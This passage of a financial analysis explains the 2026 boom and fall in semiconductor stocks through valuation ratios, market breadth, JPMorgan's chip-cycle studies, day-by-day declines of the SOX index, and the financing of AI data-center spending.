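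Because unrealistic forecasts could make shares look cheap, J.P. Morgan Asset Management also compared the price-to-earnings ratio with the growth that companies had already achieved. Chip shares looked even cheaper on that measure. This is a poor test for a cyclical industry, because past growth tends to be fastest near the top of the cycle. An inflation-adjusted average of ten years' earnings is a better basis because it includes bad years. Rothschild & Co found that the gap between a ratio based on that average and the forward ratio was the widest on record for US shares. Either profits had risen to a permanently higher level, or investors were relying on unusually optimistic forecasts.

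Capital Economics, a research firm, took the second view. It warned in late June that expectations for future earnings were becoming unrealistic, but still forecast that the S&P 500 would reach 8,250 by the end of 2026 before falling to 6,500 a year later.

Chip shares became cheaper relative to forecast earnings as prices fell. The forward ratio dropped to nearly 19 in late July, and EconoTimes' *Chip Valuations Hit Multiyear Lows as Goldman Flags a Possible 2027 Peak* (2026) put it at about 12.16 on November 3. Falling prices explain only part of this drop. MarketWatch's *Chip stocks are suffering from a 'crisis of confidence'* (2026) reported that chip shares were still up 50% for the year at the end of October, which would put the SOX about 27% below its record. With unchanged forecasts, that decline would have lowered the ratio from 22 to about 16. Analysts must have raised their forecasts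 by roughly a third, even if the figures do not cover exactly the same companies.

So investors had stopped believing that the profits would last, rather than reacting to lower profit forecasts. At a ratio of 12.16, earnings could fall 45% short of forecasts and buyers would still be paying about 22 times actual earnings, the same ratio as in June. That is a large margin for error, but Micron's earnings fell by much more than 45% in both of its downturns.

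Some analysts therefore saw the low ratios as a bad sign. MarketWatch's *Micron and Sandisk stocks might look like bargains* (2026) reported on November 20 that memory shares had historically looked cheap when memory prices were at their peak. By then Micron was 51% below its high and Sandisk 73% below. Only earnings in 2027 and 2028 can show whether the shares were cheap or the forecasts were wrong.

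### Market breadth and price-to-sales ratios

Cembalest listed some signals without giving figures. Two of them, low market breadth and a large share of market value in stocks with high price-to-sales ratios, relate to whether the whole market had become too dependent on a few expensive companies.

Pictet Asset Management, a Swiss fund manager, measured the S&P 500's breadth by the proportion of its companies that had beaten the index over ten-week periods. In late May 2026 that proportion was the lowest since at least 2007.

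Low breadth doesn't mean that most shares are falling. Suppose one company makes up 40% of an index and gains 30%, while nine smaller ones gain 5% each. The index rises 15%, and only one company in ten has beaten it, although all ten have gained. This is more likely when a few companies are very large, and the ten largest made up about 40% of the S&P 500's value in June 2026, compared with 17% in 2015. (Cembalest noted that only Japan and India had less concentrated markets.)

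Pictet found that narrow markets had not prevented good returns afterward, because other shares could catch up. However, its chart starts in 2007, so it leaves out the dot-com boom. The finding would also reassure owners of an index fund more than owners of chip shares, because a market can broaden while its former leaders fall. When hedge funds sold their recent winners in July, the S&P 500 stayed nearly flat because other shares held up.

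The price-to-sales ratio is a company's market value divided by its annual revenue. It equals the price-to-earnings ratio multiplied by the profit margin:

$$\frac{\text{price}}{\text{sales}} = \frac{\text{price}}{\text{earnings}} \times \frac{\text{earnings}}{\text{sales}}$$

Chip shares could look expensive relative to sales but cheap relative to earnings. Micron's quarterly revenue rose 346% in a year, to about 4.5 times its earlier level, according to *AI spending boom accelerates as Big Tech pours trillions into infrastructure* (Estrada, 2026). Its share price rose to 9.4 times its earlier level, so its price-to-sales ratio roughly doubled. Its price-to-earnings ratio fell 29% because its profit margin had about tripled. A high price-to-sales ratio is therefore a warning that shareholders are relying on high margins, which rarely last in a cyclical industry.

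Cembalest did not say what he counted as a high ratio, but investors often use ten times sales. Intel passed that level in May, when it was worth more than $560 billion and had annual revenue of about $53 billion. After the dot-com crash, Scott McNealy, who ran the computer maker Sun Microsystems, called such a price absurd for his company. To repay shareholders within ten years, he said, Sun would have had to pay out all its revenue as dividends, leaving nothing for wages, research or taxes.

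The technology shares that Brunnermeier and Nagel picked out by their high price-to-sales ratios crashed after March 2000, but a single episode is limited evidence that such ratios signal a crash. The total market value of companies above a cutoff can also jump when one large company crosses it. With a cutoff of 10, a giant company whose ratio rises from 9.9 to 10.1 adds its entire value to the total.

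### JPMorgan's November study of the chip cycle

By late November the SOX had fallen almost 40% from its high, and JPMorgan's Asia-Pacific technology analysts checked inventories, production capacity, delivery times and long-term contract prices for signs that the chip industry itself had peaked. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Finds No Broad Peak Signal Across Semiconductor Cycle* (2026) reported that they found no industry-wide warning, though they were cautious about memory.

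The best evidence that prices were justified was low inventory. Cloud companies held only two to three weeks' worth of AI chips, compared with 10 to 12 weeks in the 2018 downturn. If a customer has 11 weeks of chips in storage and decides it needs only three, it can stop buying for eight weeks without slowing construction. A customer with only two weeks of chips has to keep ordering for as long as it keeps building. Low inventories do not help chip makers if customers decide to build less. The comparison is a little loose, because the 2018 downturn was in memory and the 2026 figure covers AI-related chips.

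The analysts expected no meaningful new capacity before early 2028. Spending on chip-making equipment was only about 60% above its 2022 low, a much smaller rise than in past cycles, according to 金融界's *摩根大通称半导体四项核心指标未发出见顶预警，行业上行周期有望延续至2028年* (2026), a Chinese summary. The analysts thought demand for AI computing could weaken by 5% to 10% in some areas without causing a general retreat by buyers.

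Industry revenue had grown year over year for 37 months in a row, the longest such run in 50 years, according to *半导体周期见顶？小摩：AI驱动景气有望延续至2028年* (2026), another Chinese summary. The upswing in shipments, though, was slightly shorter than earlier ones, which suggests that higher prices contributed a lot to the growth. Buyers had probably not stockpiled a huge surplus of chips, but prices can fall much faster than manufacturers can close factories.

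Long-term contracts for memory were the analysts' main concern. In July, Google and Meta's five-year deals looked like evidence of lasting demand, and some of Micron's agreements require customers to pay whether or not they take the chips, as Vellante described. But buyers are most willing to lock in prices when they most fear a shortage, which tends to be late in a boom. Customers will also have a strong reason to renegotiate if market prices later fall far below the contract price. The analysts saw no similar rush to fix prices outside memory.

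They concluded that share prices already reflected a downturn in 2028 and could recover if no evidence of one appeared within about three months. One of the Chinese summaries added that the SOX had fallen further than in any downturn since the financial crisis. This is wrong, because the index lost about 46% between December 2021 and October 2022.

Chip shares can keep falling while the industry is healthy, because investors usually sell before business deteriorates. Micron's shares peaked in late May 2018, but its revenue kept rising through the quarter that ended on August 30. None of the four indicators had given an industry-wide warning by the time the SOX had lost almost 40%, so they did little to help shareholders avoid that loss.

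The analysts also described how the shortage could end early. US limits on exports of AI chips to Southeast Asia could coincide with a funding freeze at neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out AI computing power, and leave suppliers with unsold chips. US hyperscalers and SpaceX had so far taken the extra supply. Stricter rules for the most advanced AI models could also reduce demand for training, which the analysts estimated used more than half of all AI computing power. Cembalest had written in June that running finished models already used the majority, so estimates within JPMorgan differed on how much demand was at risk.

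## How chip stocks fell from July to December 2026

Chip shares fell in two stages after their record close on June 22. The SOX lost 20.6% in July, then recovered to within 10% of its record by October 6. The second fall was deeper. Ehsan (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that the index lost 15.36% in October and 11.70% in November, its first consecutive monthly losses of more than 10% since 2008.

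| Date in 2026 | SOX close | Distance below the record |
|---|---|---|
| June 22 | 14,634.72 | Record |
| September 30 | 12,628.62 | 13.7% |
| October 6 | 13,217.82 | 9.7% |
| October 16 | 11,137.29 | 23.9% |
| October 30 | 10,688.80 | 27.0% |
| November 5 | 9,011.14 | 38.4% |
| November 13 | 10,146.32 | 30.7% |
| November 20 | 8,408.59 | 42.5% |
| November 30 | 9,438.71 | 35.5% |
| December 3 | 10,002.29 | 31.7% |
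| December 4 | 9,362.48 | 36.0% |

On November 20 the index's fall passed 40%, the threshold Greenwood and colleagues used to define a crash, but by the close of the next trading day the fall was back under 40%. On December 4 the index was still 32% higher than at the start of the year.

Press reports usually attribute a one-day fall in share prices to a piece of news. The news may explain why prices fell that day, but not why they fell 12% instead of 3%. The rest of the fall can come from people who must sell because prices are falling, from a lack of buyers, or from investors changing their minds about what the companies are worth.

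### July's fall and the recovery

By July 17 the SOX was in a bear market. On July 28 the KOSPI closed nearly 11% lower, and the SOX fell by as much as 6% during the day. Roytburg listed three explanations that were circulating that day. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, had raised $8.6 billion, and its shares had jumped 466% on their first day of trading in Shanghai. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that a Chinese company was mass-producing advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Investors also feared that hyperscalers were spending too much on AI.

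Chinese competition would threaten memory makers because their profits depended on scarcity. Matt Bryson, a chip analyst at the brokerage Wedbush, thought the fear was misplaced. Chinese companies had been able to buy this type of machine for years, so making it at home did not change what they could produce. Export controls still kept the most advanced machines, which print finer patterns, out of China. Chip makers can produce advanced memory without those machines, but it takes more steps and costs more. Most of CXMT's chips were going into Chinese computers and phones.

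The worry about spending was harder to dismiss. Alphabet had just reported the largest quarterly profit in corporate history, with cloud revenue up 82%. But it raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to as much as $205 billion, more than double the $91 billion it spent in 2025, and its shares had their worst day of the year.

This hurt chip makers even though they receive much of that money. Until then, investors had been buying chip shares and selling hyperscalers. In July the correlation between the two groups reached a record low of −31%, meaning they tended to move in opposite directions. Ohsung Kwon, a strategist at Wells Fargo, argued that both groups should fall together if investors began to doubt the return on the spending, because hyperscalers might then spend less.

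The late-July news can't have started the fall, because the SOX had already lost a fifth of its value when Alphabet reported its results, the week before CXMT's shares began trading on July 27. Investors may have anticipated the CXMT listing, but much of the observable selling had little to do with China. Hedge funds had been cutting their chip holdings since the second half of June, Korean borrowers were receiving margin calls by mid-July, and Situational Awareness was selling to repay its lenders at the end of the month. The evidence that forced selling deepened the fall is stronger for July than for any later month.

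Chip stocks recovered at least part of their losses, as prices should after forced selling. Vanguard reported a 93% return for the first half of 2026, which implies that the SOX was near 13,670 at the end of June and fell to about 10,850 in July. By October 6 it had regained roughly three-fifths of its fall from its record high.

However, Amazon also reported its fifth consecutive quarter of faster cloud growth, hyperscalers raised their spending plans, and the Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged, as UBS noted. That news would have lifted chip shares even without forced selling.

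### Eight losing days in October

The second fall began on October 7 without a dramatic event. The SOX closed lower on all eight trading days through October 16, losing 15.7% in its longest run of declines since October 2008, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026).

Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell 8 Days in a Row*, blamed the fall on oil prices, interest rates and doubts about whether AI spending would pay off. US crude oil reached $101.91 a barrel on October 14, and the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds was 5.10% the next day. Expensive oil adds to inflation, which makes the Federal Reserve more likely to raise rates. Higher rates reduce what investors will pay for distant profits. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $68 today at an interest rate of 4%, and about $61 at 5%.

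Oil and interest rates affect nearly every company, though, and the S&P 500 lost only 1.6% between October 6 and October 19, while the SOX lost 14.4%. Chip shares were not especially expensive relative to forecast earnings, so there was no obvious reason for them to be much more sensitive to interest rates than other shares. Most of the fall must have come from doubts about chips and AI, or from investors unwinding their positions.

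Ehsan described the selling as orderly, partly because the VIX, a measure of expected market volatility, was only 16.46 on October 15. But the VIX is based on options on the S&P 500, so it can stay low while one industry falls sharply and the rest of the market holds steady.

That month, the International Monetary Fund warned that borrowing and concentrated holdings could deepen a fall in AI-related assets. EconoTimes pointed out that the IMF did not name these factors as the cause of October's decline.

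On October 30, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was down more than 7% by late morning. Intel was down 28%, and other large chip companies were down between under 4% and about 11%, according to EconoTimes' *Intel Leads Semiconductor Selloff as Philadelphia Index Falls More Than 7%* (2026). Wells Fargo cut its price targets for Intel, Sandisk, Alphabet and Amazon the same day.

Nvidia's stock did better than most chip stocks in October and much worse in November. The returns of the two largest chip funds reflect this. In early December, Nvidia made up 17% of the VanEck Semiconductor ETF and 6% of the iShares Semiconductor ETF. The VanEck fund lost less than the iShares fund in October (14.2% against 17.1%) but more in November (14.0% against 12.3%). Nvidia's shares fell 25% in November, while those of Broadcom, which also designs AI chips, fell less than 1%. The two months therefore look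 like separate waves of selling, centered on different companies.

### JPMorgan's comparison of October with July

On October 14, partway through the eight-day slide, Nikolaos Panigirtzoglou's team at JPMorgan published a note on investment flows. Panigirtzoglou had written in June about how value-at-risk limits can cause waves of selling. The October note concentrated on Korean memory shares and compared their latest fall with July's. (The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn wrote "July last year" in its account of the note, but the events it described, including a buyback announced that August, belong to 2026.)

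The team thought fear of competition in memory chips had triggered both falls. Ehsan gave a different explanation for the wider chip index, and both may be right about different shares. The team was worried because several things that had helped prices recover in the summer were now missing.

In July, individuals bought Korean shares heavily through both leveraged and ordinary ETFs. In October, the team found almost no sign that foreigners were buying through leveraged funds or that Koreans were buying through ordinary ones. These figures exclude shares people bought directly, so they may understate demand.

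Short sellers had first helped to push prices down, but they also supported the summer recovery because they eventually had to buy back the shares they had borrowed and sold. In July, the number of shares in EWY, the largest foreign-listed fund of Korean stocks, rose by about 30%, mainly because short sellers needed shares to borrow. They bought shares back in August, which added to the rebound.

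Short positions in EWY barely changed in October. They were also low in Micron, Sandisk, Western Digital, Seagate and the main chip ETFs. Low short positions made a sharp rebound less likely, but they do not explain the fall, since fewer short sellers also means less selling.

Leveraged ETFs had also grown again since the end of July, when their assets hit a low relative to the value of the shares they tracked. By mid-October, this ratio was about 70% of the way from its April low to its June high. A given fall in share prices would therefore make the funds sell more than at the end of July, but less than in June.

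Finally, Samsung and SK Hynix had finished their share buybacks by mid-October, which removed a large source of demand. On August 20 the two companies had announced plans to buy $40 billion of their own shares by November, but they bought faster than planned. For eight weeks they bought roughly $1 billion per trading day, about a third of the $3 billion in net purchases that Korean individuals made during the July 13 crash, when they bought heavily.

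The warning held up well over the next few weeks. The SOX lost another 24% from October 16 to November 20, with no recovery like the one in August and September. But the team had not predicted the news that hurt chip shares in November. The outlook for interest rates had also changed since July, when the Federal Reserve held rates steady. By mid-November, traders considered a December increase nearly certain. The lack of buyers may have made the second fall worse, but it was not the only difference between the two falls.

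### November 5: the election and data centers

On November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress and voters approved most of 41 ballot measures to slow data center construction, according to *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026). Investors also feared that new Democratic governors would pause construction, and fewer data centers would mean fewer chip orders.

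The next day, investors mostly sold shares in the companies most closely tied to data center construction. Vistra, which generates electricity, lost 14%, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, lost 13%. Nvidia lost 3%. Some hyperscalers' shares rose, perhaps because a slower build-out would let them spend less. The Dow Jones Industrial Average had its best day after a midterm election in 44 years.

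A day later, on November 5, the SOX fell 12.25%, its largest daily fall since March 2020, after Korea's KOSPI had dropped 5.28% overnight. AMD lost 17.3% and Micron 17.5%, as International Business Times reported in *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026). This time the largest technology companies fell as well. That fits Kwon's July argument, because it suggests investors had moved from asking who would lose orders to asking whether AI spending was worthwhile at all.

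CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) linked the fall to the Democratic victories, but the election was probably not the only cause. Qualcomm and Arm each fell about 11% after disappointing results from technology companies, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) noted that market coverage also cited doubts about AI valuations. Investors had also known the main election results since Wednesday morning, a day before the fall, which is another reason to doubt that the election alone caused it.

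About 15 minutes after trading opened, the index was down 5.68%, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股半导体板块遭遇重挫 费城半导体指数跌超5% AMD、闪迪跌逾10%* (2026). By early afternoon it had fallen by as much as about 11%, and it closed down 12.25%, so more than half of the day's fall came after the first 15 minutes or so.

Leveraged funds would produce this kind of selling near the close. After a fall of 12.25%, a fund that triples the index's daily return must sell 73.5 cents of exposure for each dollar of assets it had that morning. Ordinary investors selling late in the day would leave the same pattern in prices, so the late fall is consistent with forced selling but does not prove it.

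### November 16 to 24: Nvidia's troubles

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before its November quarterly results. On November 16, the day before the results, Nvidia fell 4.1%, while Intel, Micron, Marvell and Arm each lost more than 6%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026).

On Friday, November 20, Reuters reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was examining possible accounting issues at Nvidia. The company's shares fell 14%, according to *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026). Reuters could not establish which issues the SEC was looking at or when the examination began. It also stressed that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing and that many end without action, according to *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026), an article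 in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

The SOX lost 10.73% that day, mostly because of falls in companies whose accounts nobody had questioned. Nvidia's shares can account for only a small part of the loss. A 14% fall in them lowers the value of a fund with 6% of its money in Nvidia by less than one percentage point, and that of the VanEck fund, which has 17%, by about 2.4 points.

Investors had a plausible reason to sell other chip stocks on the news. Nvidia sells more AI chips than anyone else, so its accounts are among the best evidence of how strong demand is. If its sales were weaker than they looked, its suppliers and competitors would probably have the same problem. Investors had already reacted badly in July to reports that Nvidia would guarantee some customers' financing. But on November 20 they knew only that the SEC was asking questions. Robinhood's customers were also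 selling heavily that day.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday, November 23, and the SOX rose 14.03%. On Tuesday it fell 7.88%, erasing almost two-thirds of the gain. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) reports only two other cases since 1994 in which the index gained at least 10% and then lost at least 7% the next day. One came during the pandemic crash of March 2020, and the other in April 2025, when President Trump paused most of his new tariffs.

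No single piece of news explains Tuesday's fall. The Associated Press noted in *Wall Street's sugar high quickly disappears* (2026) that Huang's return had not settled investors' deeper concerns about AI. Analog Devices stock fell 17% after the company forecast a lower profit margin, despite record quarterly results. Choe (2026) reported in *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* that much of the rest of the stock market rose.

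Ehsan thought the quick reversal showed that Monday's buyers were less committed than those in April 2025. The reversal may also mean that few investors were willing to trade against a large move in either direction. A change of chief executive at one company is very unlikely to have raised the long-term profits of 30 companies by 14%, yet too few investors sold on Monday to stop prices from rising that much.

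### December 4: OpenAI's flat revenue

The SOX rose 8.9% between November 27 and December 3, then fell 6.4% on December 4. That day's news included a Wall Street Journal report, cited by Ehsan via CNBC, that OpenAI had ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue (its current rate of sales extended over a full year). The figure had hardly changed in two months and was almost 20% below OpenAI's internal target, which implies a target of about $62 billion.

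Unlike the earlier triggers, this one concerned the money that ultimately pays for chips. In June, Cembalest had pointed to slower growth at AI developers as a risk. But two flat months are a short record, and they do not show whether customers were spending less on AI or switching to OpenAI's competitors. If they were switching, chip makers might lose little.

Nvidia also said it would miss the December 4 deadline for its quarterly report and expected to file by December 9. The two pieces of bad news came on the same day, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the fall. AMD and Broadcom each lost about 8%.

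### When an investor would have had to sell

Analysts were calling chip shares stretched by late April, two months before the peak. The SOX first closed above 10,000 on April 23, at 10,078.57. An investor who sold at that close would have missed a further 45% rise but had slightly more money on December 4 than one who held on.

| Date of sale | SOX at the sale | Index on November 20, compared with the sale | Index on December 4, compared with the sale |
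|---|---|---|---|
| April 23 | 10,078.57 | 17% lower | 7% lower |
| June 22 | 14,634.72 | 43% lower | 36% lower |
| June 30 | about 13,670 | about 38% lower | about 31% lower |
| October 6 | 13,217.82 | 36% lower | 29% lower |

An investor who sold in April had to wait a long time for a small benefit. On October 6, the index was still 31% above their sale price. It was 11% below that price on November 5 and slightly above it again on November 13, so whether the sale looks wise depends heavily on the date used for comparison.

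Selling in late June worked far better, even without catching the exact peak. Someone who read Cembalest's report and waited until June 30 to sell would have avoided a loss of about 31%. An investor who ignored every warning until October 6 and sold then could have avoided nearly as much.

An investor who sold when the SOX looked stretched would probably not have sold in June. The index was 48% above its 200-day moving average in late April, and anyone who took that as the signal to sell would have been out of the market for two months by June 22. An investor who waited for the gap to reach 75% might never have sold.

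Investors who sold also had to decide when to buy back in. An investor who sold at the end of June and bought back a month later would have avoided July's 20.6% loss and then gained more than 20% by October 6. If they had kept holding, they would have been down about 14% on the new purchase by December 4.

### Spending on AI, and the money to pay for it

Lower share prices do not directly reduce a company's cash. When one investor sells Nvidia shares to another, the buyer pays the seller, not Nvidia. Lower prices do affect the company if it wants to sell new shares, borrow, or pay employees in stock.

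Hyperscalers kept raising their spending plans while chip shares fell. In late July, the credit rating agency Moody's expected the six largest to spend about $785 billion in 2026 and close to $1 trillion in 2027. After that week's results, UBS forecast total AI spending of $900 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. By October, analysts' forecasts for hyperscalers' capital spending had reached $1 trillion, three times the early 2025 figure, according to Bank of America's Sebastian Raedler. These forecasts cover different groups of companies and possibly different years, but none suggests that July's fall in share prices led to cuts.

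Raedler still warned that "most major capital cycles of the past have ended in disappointment". UBS also thought that higher spending in the near term would make that level harder to sustain into 2028. Companies often commit to data centers years in advance, so spending could stay high for some time after investors lose confidence.

Financing was also still available, at least to the best-known companies. Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing in the week of November 16, one of the worst of the year for chip shares. By November 24, its shares had fallen below their offering price, according to the Associated Press article *Tech stocks wane a day after a Huang rally* (2026). Anthropic kept the money it had raised, and the investors who bought in the offering bore the loss. But a lower share price makes the next round more expensive, because the company must sell more shares to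 raise the same amount, leaving existing shareholders with a smaller part of the business. To raise $10 billion, a company must sell 100 million shares at $100 each, or 125 million at $80.

OpenAI's revenue shortfall could affect financing more than the fall in chip shares. If its revenue stayed $12 billion a year below target and its costs did not change, it would need an extra $12 billion a year from investors or lenders, who both had reasons to be cautious.

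Smaller cloud companies were more vulnerable. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, was among those whose shares fell sharply after the election, because delays to building permits in Texas would hurt it before they hurt its main customers, the hyperscalers. Nvidia's guarantees were meant to help customers borrow more cheaply, and Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, did not think Nvidia expected to pay out on them. But a guarantee is worth less to a lender if the guarantor is in trouble, so a long SEC inquiry could raise borrowing costs for companies that rely on Nvidia's support.

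Rising interest rates threatened the AI build-out more directly than falling chip stocks did. In June JPMorgan expected lenders to provide $4.1 trillion of the funding for AI projects through 2030. Once companies had borrowed all of it, each additional percentage point of interest would cost them $41 billion a year.
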